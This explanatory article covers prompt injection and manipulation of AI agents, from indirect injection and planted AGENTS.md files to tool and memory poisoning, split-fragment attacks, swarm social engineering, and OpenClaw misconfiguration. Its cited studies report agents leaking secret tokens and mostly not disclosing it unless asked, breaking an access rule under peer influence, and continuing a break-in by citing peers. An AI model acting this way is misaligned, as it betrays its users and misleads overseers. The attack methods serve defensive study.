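# Configuring AI agents safely and protecting them from manipulation

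## Why text that an agent reads can change what it does

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by choosing a series of actions and carrying them out with tools. A tool is any operation the agent can call, such as reading mail, running a command or making a payment. People use agents to write software, browse the web and deal with correspondence, all of which involve reading text that neither the user nor the developer wrote. Some of that text contains instructions, and language models sometimes follow them. An agent that does so may send an email or delete a file, whereas a chatbot would only give an odd answer. Security researchers call it prompt injection when an attacker writes text to make a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user.

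### The agent loop

A language model takes a sequence of text and produces a continuation. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, does everything else. Michael Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and agents in general follow the same basic cycle.

The harness first assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, a description of each available tool, some facts about the working environment and, at the end, the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, which is just text in a fixed format. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

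Two details of this design matter for security. First, each new prompt begins with the old one, so a web page that the agent fetched at its second step is still in the prompt at its fortieth, unless the prompt has grown too long and the harness has condensed it. Second, the model only proposes actions and the harness executes them, so software or a person can refuse an action before it runs.

Many tools come from someone other than the agent's developer. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard introduced in November 2024, lets agents find and call tools that separate servers offer. A company can put its calendar or customer records behind such a server and connect any compatible agent to it. The tool descriptions go into the prompt, so whoever operates the server writes part of what the model reads. Bolin notes that the server can also change its list of tools during a conversation.

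### A supplier's message

Suppose an employee has an assistant with access to her mail and her company's files. She asks it to summarise a message from a supplier. The message covers delivery dates and a price change, and it also contains an instruction to forward a contract to an outside address.

1. The harness builds the prompt from the developer's instructions, the descriptions of the tools (read mail, search files, send mail) and the employee's request.
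2. The model proposes a call that opens the message. The harness runs it and appends the whole message to the prompt, including the instruction about the contract.
3. The harness queries the model again. The prompt now holds two passages that ask for something, one from the employee and one from the supplier, or from whoever wrote in the supplier's name.
4. If the model acts only on the employee's request, it writes the summary and the loop ends. If it also acts on the other passage, it proposes a search for the contract and then an email with the contract attached. Unless someone has built in a check, the harness runs both calls, because they have exactly the same form as calls that serve the employee.
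5. The model writes the summary. It may be a perfectly good one, and the employee may notice nothing.

The attacker needed only an email address to write to, not a password or an account with the company. The instruction also looks ordinary, since suppliers often ask their customers for paperwork. If the employee had typed the same sentence herself, the assistant should have done as she asked. The sentence is an attack because of who wrote it, so the assistant's safety depends heavily on whether the model can keep track of where an instruction came from.

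### Why the model cannot reliably tell who is speaking

Older software had a similar problem and solved it. In an SQL injection, a website pastes a visitor's input into a command for its database, and the input contains a command of its own. The fix is to send the database the command and the input separately, so that it never interprets the input as a command. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) hoped that language models could be fixed the same way, with one channel for instructions and another for data. Niel Thiart then pointed out that one of OpenAI's models already accepted the two separately, but attacks through the data channel still worked. By April 2023, Willison had added a note that the fix looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

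In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a language model has no built-in separation between commands and data. A database engine processes the two differently, but a language model only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the tokens so far, whether they come from the employee's request or the supplier's message.

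As a substitute, developers label the text by placing each part of the prompt between tags that assign it a role. Codex ranks these roles from system to developer to user to assistant, and agents commonly have a further role for tool output, which the model should use as information but never obey. Developers train their models to respect this ranking. But the tags are tokens too, so they have authority only to the extent that the training worked.

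Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how strong that habit is inside the models. They wrapped ordinary passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to predict the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the words were identical in all five versions, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied it to 200 real conversations between users and assistants, with the users' words moved into tool tags, where the supplier's instruction was in the example. Across four models, the classifier gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88% and "tool" no more than 20%, although it should have identified the text as tool output if the models relied on the tags.

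So the model's internal representation of who is speaking depends mostly on how the text sounds. The tags have only a small effect, even though they alone are meant to distinguish a command from a document. In one of the four models, changing the tag lowered the probability of "user" from 99.7% to 87.6%.

The same measurement also predicts what agents do. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file while it was summarising a web page, varying only the framing around the command. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier rated the command least like a user's words, and 70% of the time when it rated the command most like them. This is a correlation, and the framing could have worked in some other way. A second test comes closer to showing a cause. The researchers imitated a model's own reasoning style in outside text, then had another model reword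 the passages to remove the style but keep the argument. In chat tests with harmful requests, the success rate dropped from 61% to 10% after the rewording.

These results are limited to four models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Ye and colleagues leave larger ones to future work. Crude attacks mostly fail. When the researchers hid a plain fake user command in a web page, all but one of the models they tested complied in 0 to 2% of attempts. The exception, the small open model gpt-oss-20b, complied in 26%. The researchers think models have learned to recognize common attacks, which helps much less against unfamiliar ones.

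Whether this can be fixed is disputed. Ye and colleagues treat a clean internal separation of roles as an open research problem, so a solution may be possible. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection. Neither position has been proved, and the two lead to quite different practical advice.

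### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The supplier's message is an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places text in content that the agent reads as it works, such as a message, a web page or the output of a tool. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, defines a direct prompt injection as one in which the user types malicious text into the system to override its developer's instructions. An indirect injection instead works against the user, who typically never sees the text. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it.

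Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, although people often use the terms interchangeably, a confusion Willison (2024) objected to. He defines jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into a model, whereas prompt injection requires an application to join trusted text to untrusted text (quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*). Usage still varies. For example, Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection when it imitates a more privileged role.

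Forwarding a contract doesn't break any rule about dangerous content, so a model that refused every request for help with a weapon could still send the contract to the wrong person. For anyone choosing a model, a good record against jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle the supplier's message.

Preamble says in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) that it privately reported the attack to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, about four months before the attack was named. On 11 September, Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3, told to translate a text, followed an instruction inside the text instead, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain a trick. The next day Willison proposed the name "prompt injection", after SQL injection. At first the attacker was usually the person typing. In *Not what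 you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker is someone other than the user. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Instructions on that page affected the model even when the user couldn't see them. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, still called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem", in a statement that Willison reproduces in *Prompt injection* (2025).

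### Three conditions for damage

An injected instruction does harm only if three things hold together.

- The text reaches the model. For the supplier's message this is hard to prevent, since reading mail from outside is what the employee wants the assistant for. Greshake and colleagues also describe attackers who plant text on public pages and push those pages up the search results, so that the agent fetches the attack itself.
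- The model complies. This is a matter of probability, and low rates are less comforting than they look. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 1% and *n* = 100 that comes to about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better.
- The agent holds the access that the instruction needs. An assistant that can read the supplier's message but can neither open the company's files nor send anything could at worst produce a misleading summary. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same comparison between an agent in a tight sandbox (an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses it can reach) and one with broad access to files and stored credentials. David C's rule of thumb for the size of the risk is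 to imagine the attacker holding the agent's tools directly.

Removing the mail, the model's readiness to follow instructions, or the assistant's access would keep the contract where it is, but it would also make the assistant less useful.

### Four views on where protection should come from

Developers often combine measures, but they and their critics disagree about which to rely on most. One approach is to train the model to ignore instructions from the wrong source. A second is to assume that the model will sometimes be deceived, and to design the surrounding system to limit what a deceived model can do. A third is to have a person or a second model check each action before the harness carries it out. This check can take account of the user and the context, and Michael and Roesner (2026) stress in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that the right permission depends on both. A fourth is to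 keep agents that read strangers' text away from sensitive data and consequential actions until something better exists, and to accept that some useful work will not get done.

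## How attackers manipulate agents

The supplier's message was a single email containing one plain instruction. Attackers can also use less obvious methods, some of which involve no instruction at all. These methods differ mainly in who can write the text and how much time can pass before it takes effect.

### Instructions in pages, mail and files

An agent reads pages, messages and documents to do its task, so anyone who can write in one of these places can put text in the prompt, whether they own a website or have only left a product review on it. The text can take effect as soon as the agent reads it. Users rarely catch it, partly because they delegated the reading and partly because they may be unable to see it. A tool that extracts a page's text usually ignores colour and size, so white letters on a white background reach the model just as the headline does.

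Coding agents also read files of standing instructions that they are meant to follow. A developer can put such a file in a project folder, named AGENTS.md for OpenAI's Codex or CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's Claude Code. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) covers a malicious AGENTS.md that the security company Forever Security found on a customer's computer.

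Nobody knew how the file had got there, but the company's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, point out that a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click or an approval. Operating systems refuse to run a downloaded program until the user agrees, but that protection doesn't cover plain text files. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in folders it trusts, and it trusts Downloads once the user has worked there. If the user then opens Codex in that folder and gives it any task, the agent changes its own settings and installs the package named in the file. The new settings apply to the whole computer, so every later session also runs the attacker's command, whichever project the user opens.

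Codex did this in more than 90% of the researchers' attempts, most of which used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator. The file's tedium seems to help. It contains 13 KB of what look like ordinary engineering guidelines, whereas Codex refuses a short request to install a package. Claude Code was harder to fool, so the researchers used a different file, which presented a settings change as the company's internal gateway. The change sent the agent's traffic, including the user's login token, to a server the researchers controlled. Claude Code complied about half the time, and with a captured token the researchers took over the account without running any code. Forever Security ran the tests itself and sells software against this kind of attack, so the exact rates deserve some caution.

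An AGENTS.md file is supposed to direct the agent, so the model makes no mistake about roles in this case. But an attacker wrote the file, and even a model that ranked its sources perfectly would obey it.

### Tampering with the task

In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) study task tampering, their term for attacks that corrupt the result of an agent's task without changing the task itself. In one case, an agent settles disputes on an online marketplace. A buyer has received a damaged item, and the platform's order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence lists the amount as $1,074.99. If the agent believes the buyer, it correctly issues a refund with the right tool, but overpays by $175.

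The buyer doesn't have to phrase this as an order. Zhang and colleagues treat a decision as based on six beliefs, and an attacker can try to change any of them. They adapt this idea from the mathematics of acting on incomplete information.

| Belief under attack | What the buyer's evidence would assert |
|---|---|
| The objective | The agent should pay the higher sum |
| The rule for choosing | Policy adds repair costs to refunds for damaged goods |
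| The consequences of an action | A smaller refund will trigger a chargeback |
| The available actions | The system cannot process a smaller refund |
| The meaning of something observed | The figure in the order record leaves out a repair allowance |
| The current state | The authorised total is already the higher sum |

Only the first row resembles a classic prompt injection. Most of the others look like information, and an agent that ignored all information from buyers couldn't settle disputes.

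Zhang and colleagues therefore define an indirect injection by its source's authority instead of its wording. Planted text is an attack if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. The buyer is the right source for why he wants his money back, so if the user asks only for his stated reason and he lies about the damage, the lie is misinformation rather than an injection. He has no authority over the amount, so a false figure is an injection.

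Applying the definition requires knowing who has authority over what. The researchers therefore wrote every user request to name the record or procedure that settles the matter. Even so, when two annotators checked 111 draft cases, they agreed on this condition 84.7% of the time. They agreed 92.8% of the time on whether the attacker could plausibly have written the text, and 98.2% of the time on whether believing it would cause a specified harm. People who use agents at work seldom say which document outranks which, so the agent often has to infer it.

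The attacker in these cases has a legitimate role in the work, as a vendor, a buyer or an outside contributor to a software project. The attacker plants the text in advance without knowing the exact task, and it takes effect only if the agent reaches a decision the text is relevant to. The benchmark pairs every attack with a task that includes such a decision, so its success rates measure how often an attack works when the agent faces that decision.

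A user who checks the result sees that the agent did the right job with the right tool. In 52 of the 90 cases the researchers kept, the damage is a wrong value in a structured field, such as an amount or an access level. In the other 38, it is in free text, such as the body of an email. The employee from the earlier example could face the same kind of attack without any mention of a contract. If she asks her assistant to pay the supplier's invoice, the supplier only has to state a higher amount than the one in her purchase order.

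Across five models with no defence, false claims about the rules, the available actions or the current state worked more often on average than attempts to set the agent's objective. A defence that detects and removes injections cut the success rate of attempts to set the objective to 2.4%, but false claims about the current state still succeeded 12.1% of the time. Another defence, which checked each tool call against a policy, barely reduced the success rate of attacks, from 17.0% to 15.4%, because a refund is a call the policy expects. Newer versions have since replaced several of these models, so the success rates may be out of date. The gap between false claims and attempts to set the objective should last longer, because it comes from what the detectors look for.

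### Instructions in pieces

*Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that splits the command into two fragments, neither of which is a complete instruction, and places them some distance apart in a long stretch of harmless filler. A closing cue, which names no action or target, tells the agent to find the marked passages, combine them and act on the result. In the supplier's message, one paragraph might mention the contract and another an outside recipient, with pages of delivery terms in between.

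People use agents because they can search long material, connect scattered passages and act on what they find, and this attack exploits those same abilities. Lee and colleagues build on earlier work in which models sometimes complied with a harmful request assembled from fragments even though they refused it when it came in one piece.

As with an ordinary injection, the attacker writes in content that the agent's tools fetch. The attack takes effect once the agent has read the cue and both fragments, which can be in different documents. Lee and colleagues also succeeded when the fragments arrived in separate tool outputs. A person or filter that checks one document at a time may therefore never encounter the whole attack. The cue seems the easiest part to detect because it is still an instruction, and a rather odd one, but a filter would have to flag it without any sign of what it is for.

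An automatic search finds the wording for the fragments and the cue. A program tries each candidate on the target agent. One language model then grades how far the attack got, on a scale from 1 to 10, and explains what went wrong, and another uses that explanation to revise the wording. Over several rounds, the fragments can change from pieces of an order into unremarkable statements of fact. The search averaged a 61.4% success rate across seven models working with email, GitHub and Slack, compared with 32.8% for a similar search that left the instruction whole.

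This method assumes that the attacker can run the target agent many times and watch every tool call. That seems realistic for a product that anyone can buy. Against a company's private assistant, the attacker would probably have to practise on a similar agent and hope the attack also works on the real one.

### Tools and skills that carry instructions

When an agent uses tools connected through MCP, the server's operator writes the tool descriptions that the model reads. Security researchers call it tool poisoning when an operator uses these descriptions to steer the agent. For example, a currency converter's description might include an instruction to first read a certain file and send its contents with the request. The description can affect the agent even if the agent never converts any currency, because it is in the prompt as soon as the harness loads it. It can also affect how the agent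 uses tools from other, honest servers.

Users are unlikely to notice, because many applications show them a tool's name and perhaps a summary, but not the full text that the model receives. Reading the full text before connecting a server helps only until the server's operator changes it, which could happen in the middle of a conversation.

Skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and sometimes code that extend what an agent can do, raise a similar problem. A skill's author controls its text, which typically takes effect when the user gives the agent a task the skill covers, possibly long after installation. Like a malicious AGENTS.md, a malicious skill is hard to spot because it consists of instructions the agent is supposed to follow, and one bad step among forty good ones looks much like the rest. If the skill includes code, that code may be able to do harm once it runs without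 manipulating the model.

Programmers know this risk from public libraries of ready-made code. The planted AGENTS.md tried to install a package from one such library, npm. Forever Security says the campaign behind the package went unnoticed for about two years.

### Text that waits in memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions, for example about a user's preferences or the state of a project, and the harness adds these notes to later prompts. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets the agent to save the attacker's text as a note. Suppose the employee's assistant, while summarising the supplier's message, stores a note to send copies of this supplier's contracts to a certain address for archiving. Three weeks later, the employee asks the assistant to file a contract, and it sends a copy to the attacker.

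The attacker doesn't choose when the damage happens, and the attack works only if the agent saves the note and later retrieves it. But the delay makes the attack harder to trace, because the supplier's message is no longer in the prompt when the damage happens. Anyone who looks into the later session finds a normal request from the employee and a note that the assistant wrote itself.

The note may even influence the agent more than the message did. The attacks that Ye and colleagues tested worked much better when they imitated the model's own reasoning style, and a note in the agent's own words already has that style. If their result carries over to stored notes, saving a false claim to memory would remove the last sign that it came from a stranger.

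Researchers already automate these attacks. Lee and colleagues based their main comparison on Trojan Hippo, a method by Das and colleagues that uses evolutionary search to adapt persistent injections to an agent's memory. Attackers can also plant persistent text outside memory. The changed Codex settings had much the same effect, although the attacker left a command for the software to run rather than information for the model to act on.

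### An offer of help from 24 agents

Unlike the methods above, social engineering requires a conversation. The attacker persuades the agent openly, by using a false identity, applying pressure or offering help, instead of hiding instructions.

TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys* describes a test by the technology company AE Studio. Nine coding agents, each built on a different model, had to repair a broken pricing service. Each held a secret token and had explicit written instructions to keep it private. The agents could get the solution from a forum with 24 other agents, but newcomers first had to post their token and run a setup script.

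Over 181 trials, the agents posted the token in 15% and ran the script in 24%. On ordinary forums, the rates were 2% and 0%. The swarm made its demand openly, and the forum did contain the solution it offered in return. The comparison doesn't show whether a single agent offering the same trade would have been as effective as the swarm.

TechRadar also reports 43 cases in which an agent handed over the token and 117 in which one ran the script. These counts can't come from the 181 trials alone if the percentages are right, because 15% of 181 is about 27 and 24% is about 43. The researchers ran further experiments, and the counts probably pool all of them, but nobody can convert them into rates without the total number of runs.

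In a further experiment, the researchers told some agents that this was their final attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed. Of these, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% of agents that were not told this. The threat came from the people who set the task, not from the forum, so a user who tries to motivate an agent this way may make it easier for others to exploit.

In another experiment, the instructions didn't mention the forum. HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests*, a second-hand account, reports that in 49 such runs, 80% of the agents opened the forum and 59% signed up. Three posted the token and five ran the script. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a stalled agent can fall for the attack even when nobody directs it to the forum.

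The models differed a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request from the swarm in 50 trials, though its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 accounted for most of the leaked tokens. The providers' content filters cut short the trials of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so neither has a complete score. The models that leaked most were cheaper than GPT-6.1-Sol, and TechRadar links the pattern to price. But those models also have openly available weights and come from other developers with their own training methods, so with so few models tested, price may have little to do with it.

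The agents seldom volunteered what they had done. Of the 43 that gave away the token, only 8 told their users unprompted, but all 43 acknowledged it when the researchers asked directly. Of the 117 that ran the script, 15 volunteered this and 109 admitted it when asked. Asking an agent afterwards what it had shared and run would therefore have uncovered nearly all of these cases.

### When peers argue and when they set an example

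A test at the security company Check Point partly contradicts the idea that agents give in to pressure from their peers. In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, Laurmaa describes an agent in a finance team that needed a file from a folder its instructions had put off limits. It could obey the rule by reporting that it was stuck. The researchers scripted updates that ten teammates posted on a shared board.

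When the teammates argued openly for opening the folder, the agent's rule violations fell from 33% to between 9 and 17%. Some teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied, others compared the harm of blocked work with that of a brief look, and one asked the agent to return an earlier favour. But when the agent merely saw teammates change their minds, violations rose from 44% with no reversals to 98% with eight.

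So a capable model can be wary of an open appeal but still follow the example of other agents. GPT-6.1-Sol's refusals on the AE Studio forum are consistent with that wariness. Laurmaa's team tested only one model, without an attacker, in a scenario tuned so that the agent would start out undecided, which makes large swings more likely. Still, somebody who controlled several accounts on a shared board could stage the reversals, and the manipulation might not show in the agent's logs. In more than 400 violations, the agent never named a teammate as a reason. But during the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents did cite its peers, justifying its decision to continue with the words "task impossible, peers doing it".

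An agent that keeps a secret when asked once may still reveal it over a longer interaction. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated a month on a social network where thousands of AI agents talked in communities. The agents violated privacy more in longer exchanges under social pressure than in single exchanges.

### People who talk agents round

Humans can do this too, often without much technique. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Sap and colleagues described agents they had set up in a live laboratory environment with persistent memory, email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, file systems and the ability to run commands. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers.

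The agents obeyed people who weren't their owners and disclosed sensitive information. According to *AI Agents Given Real System Access Failed Spectacularly*, a summary of the paper that circulated on a mailing list, they also ran destructive commands, passed unsafe behaviour on to other agents and gave false accounts of what they had done. The summary lists false identity among eleven kinds of failure. Shapira and colleagues call their study exploratory, and it can't show how often an agent would fail in normal use. The study is valuable because its agents had memory, mail and a shell all at once, and many people could talk to them, which is closer to how companies want to use agents than a test with one user and one document.

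People sometimes manipulate agents without meaning any harm. In Project Vend, which Anthropic described in June 2025, its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. The customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees, talked it into giving them discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It also gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube.

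One employee questioned the agent's staff discount, since almost every customer was on the staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. The model, Sonnet 3.7, is now old, and a newer one might hold its prices better. But an attacker would hardly have needed a trick, since customers got most of what they wanted by asking.

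### Why a filter for commands can miss persuasion

An injected command usually depends on the model giving a stranger's text the same authority as its user's instructions. Persuasion can work even when the model correctly identifies the text as a stranger's.

False authority is the form of persuasion most like an ordinary injection. The persuader claims to be the agent's owner, or says that a change comes from the company's administrators, as the file for Claude Code did with its "internal gateway". The agent then applies a sound rule (follow the owner, follow company policy) to the wrong person. True and false claims can be worded identically, so a filter that checks only the text can't reliably tell them apart. Someone has to verify the persuader's identity through a channel the persuader doesn't control.

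Attackers can use urgency to pressure an agent without giving it an order. For example, a buyer might warn of a chargeback to make the careful choice look expensive. Such warnings are sometimes true, so an agent that always ignored them would be a poor assistant when a deadline was real.

Attackers can use reciprocity to manipulate agents without lying. AE Studio's forum truthfully offered the agents what they needed in exchange for a token. Their user had already given them written instructions to protect the token, but had also told them to fix a bug, and the offer made giving up the token look like the way to fix it.

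A filter for commands typically looks for text that gives the model orders or pulls it away from its task. It may miss the forum's entry condition, which can read as a statement about how the forum works, since getting help with the bug fits the task. A stricter filter would also block honest customers who are in a hurry or whose managers really have approved the exception. Manipulation is even harder to filter in long conversations, because each message may be harmless on its own.

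The interrupted trials of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 suggest that filters can help against this, although it is unclear what triggered them. They may have reacted to the token or the script rather than the argument. Both are much easier to recognise than persuasion. A secret token, for example, is the same string whatever reason the agent had for giving it away.

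## What must be configured and what knowledge it takes

If an attacker persuades an agent with messages that no filter flags, the damage depends on what the agent can access and do. Settings largely determine this, and whoever installs the agent has to choose them in advance.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the same model, Kimi K2.5, in two related agent programs. Attempts to spread from one machine to others on the network succeeded 8.33% of the time in OpenClaw and 66.67% of the time in KimiClaw, a service built on it. These percentages look like 1 and 8 successes in 12 cases, so the true gap could be much smaller. The programs also differ in more than their settings, so settings alone may not explain the gap.

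The table lists the settings that most affect how much a manipulated agent can damage.

| Setting | Safe choice | Common mistake | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network exposure | Accept connections only from the same computer or a private network | Opening the control page to every network so that it works from a phone | Networking: addresses, ports, firewalls, proxies |
| Authentication | A login or a long random token for every caller | A short token, or none because "nobody will find it" | How programs prove who they are, including OAuth |
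| Credentials and their scope | Separate accounts for the agent, with narrow access that expires | Signing the agent in to personal accounts | OAuth scopes, API keys and how to revoke them |
| Tool permissions | Only the tools that the task needs | Blocking one command by name when another has the same effect | Operating-system permissions and what each tool can do |
| Sandboxing | An isolated environment without personal files | Filling in the sandbox settings but never switching the sandbox on | Containers, user accounts, shared folders |
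| Add-ons | A few, from known authors, reviewed before installation | Trusting download counts | Vetting software: its code, its permissions, its publisher |
| Memory | A separate history for each person who can message the agent | One shared history that strangers can write into | Where the agent stores notes and who can change them |
| Logs | Complete records that only the owner can read, with secrets removed | No records, or records in a folder that syncs to other devices | File permissions and how to read a list of tool calls |

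These settings depend on one another. For example, a sandbox protects the owner's files, but it won't protect her email if the agent inside it has credentials for her email account.

### What a new OpenClaw user decides

OpenClaw is a personal agent that runs on the user's own computer or a rented server and takes requests through apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. According to *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it as Clawdbot in November 2025 and renamed it twice in the last week of January 2026, first to Moltbot and then to OpenClaw, as it went viral. By late April, more than 360,000 people had starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub, and public trackers listed more than 100 security advisories. Li and colleagues argue that the features that made OpenClaw accessible to non-technical users, such as system-level access and an open marketplace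 for skills, also caused its most serious vulnerabilities.

OpenClaw's central program, the Gateway, runs all the time. It receives messages, acts as the harness, and serves a control page that the owner opens in a browser. Anyone who gets into the Gateway can use the agent directly, without manipulating the model. *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, written by Cruz for the security-rating company Bitsight, quotes someone who set up a decoy Gateway and saw the first probes within minutes. Some visitors tried prompt injection, but the more sophisticated ones skipped the model and tried to bypass the login and run commands.

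Setup is quick. The user picks a machine, connects a model provider and can then start chatting. But the choices the user makes during setup or soon after determine what goes in most rows of the table.

- **The machine.** A personal laptop puts the agent next to the owner's files and logged-in accounts. A rented server keeps it away from them, but usually has a public internet address.
- **The listening address.** With the "loopback" option, the Gateway accepts connections only from programs on the same computer. With "LAN", it accepts them from every network the machine is connected to, which on a rented server often means the whole internet. Another option admits only devices on a private network run with the product Tailscale.
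- **The people.** Everyone who can message the agent can ask it to use its tools.
- **The accounts and add-ons.** Each connected mailbox, code repository or smart-home system increases what an intruder can do, and so can each skill.

### The defaults and how they changed

On an ordinary computer, the current defaults for connections and messages are cautious. OpenClaw's *Security* describes a Gateway that listens on loopback. On most chat apps, a stranger who writes to the agent gets a pairing code instead of an answer, and the owner has to approve the code. In groups, the agent works only where the owner has allowed it.

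Containers are the main exception. A container is a package in which a program runs with its own file system and network connection. Nothing outside the container could reach a Gateway that listened only on loopback inside it, so in a container the Gateway listens on all interfaces. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, a Gateway that listens on anything wider than loopback will not start unless the owner has configured authentication.

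The default for commands is much looser. As of May 2026, OpenClaw's developers let the agent run commands on its host without asking for approval, and described this as a deliberate choice for a single trusted user. Even if a new owner's Gateway was closed to the internet, the agent could therefore run a command from a stranger's email if the email successfully manipulated the model.

Several defaults and options have become stricter since January:

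- Clawdbot and Moltbot could run with no authentication at all. The first release under the name OpenClaw removed that option, but Cruz found that it accepted the single letter "a" as a token. Setup now generates a token, and the Gateway rejects blank ones and examples copied from the documentation. If the owner chooses a short token, however, the built-in security audit only warns about it.
- In early February, one setting turned off device checks for the control page on any network. By May it worked only on the same computer, and by October the developers no longer listed it among the dangerous settings.
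- Since the release described in *npm openclaw 2026.3.31-beta.1*, installation of a plugin stops if a built-in scan finds critically dangerous code, unless the owner overrides it. The same applies to some skill installations.

By contrast, *npm openclaw 2026.5.10-beta.5* extended the container defaults to Fly Machines, a kind of rented server, so the Gateway now listens on all interfaces there too.

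### Defaults or user error?

In January and February 2026, internet scans found tens of thousands of OpenClaw control pages that anyone could reach. SecurityScorecard, a security-rating company, blamed the default settings. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) and Techzine report its claim that OpenClaw listens on all network interfaces unless the user restricts it. Censys, a company that scans the internet, disagrees about the default. Its report *OpenClaw in the Wild* says that the program listens locally by default and that its developers recommend an encrypted tunnel for remote access, but that some owners put it on the public internet anyway.

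Censys was right about ordinary installations. A vulnerability record in GitLab's database lists loopback as the default and covers every version up to 2026.2.9, including those in use during the scans. Cruz found that the setup asked users which address to listen on. SecurityScorecard's claim may have been true of containers, but the evidence for the container default comes from later documentation, so that default may not have applied in January. Even in a container, the owner or the hosting platform has to make the port reachable from outside.

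So most owners with an ordinary installation had changed something, but the product and the advice about it made the unsafe change easy. Cruz describes how this typically happened. People wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere, and online influencers recommended rented servers. A user who chose "LAN" and opened the control page remotely got an error message that named the setting for turning off the device check.

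Other users put the Gateway behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests from the internet and passes them on. These requests appeared to come from the Gateway's own computer, so an owner could keep the safe loopback setting and still leave the agent open to everyone. The Gateway now rejects requests from a local proxy to its protected pages until the owner configures that proxy as trusted.

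Faults in the software affected careful owners too. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) describes a connector for the messaging program BlueBubbles that accepted any request from the same computer. Behind a reverse proxy, anyone could therefore send it messages without the password the owner had set. OSV's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026) reports that in versions before 2026.2.2, a caller could skip the device check by sending a token that the Gateway never validated. That flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

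Loopback alone wasn't always enough either. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes a flaw in which one click on a malicious link sent the owner's token to the attacker, who could then run code on the computer. The owner's browser is on the local side of the loopback boundary, so a web page could use it to reach the Gateway.

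The evidence therefore suggests that users' choices, encouraged by a confusing setup, are the main cause on ordinary machines, and that containers and software flaws add to the problem. The counts don't separate containers from other installations, so they can't show what percentage each cause accounts for.

### Why the counts range from 21,000 to 135,000

The scans used different methods and ran on different days, during weeks when the number of installations was growing fast. Two later figures come from *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) and *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026).

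| Source | Date in 2026 (scan or report) | Count | What was counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Control pages, found by their titles |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | More than 30,000 | Distinct installations seen on the default port at any time in the period |
| SecurityScorecard, via SiliconANGLE | 9 February | More than 40,000 | Installations on 28,663 internet addresses |
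| Constantinescu | 12 February | More than 135,000 | Internet-facing installations |
| CyberDesserts | 31 March | 63,070 | Installations that answered Censys' probes |

Censys searched for page titles containing Clawdbot or Moltbot, so it may have missed pages that already carried the new name. Cruz added up daily scans, so the total includes installations that had gone offline by the end. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard counted 40,214 installations on those 28,663 addresses, so counting installations instead of addresses raises the result by about 40%.

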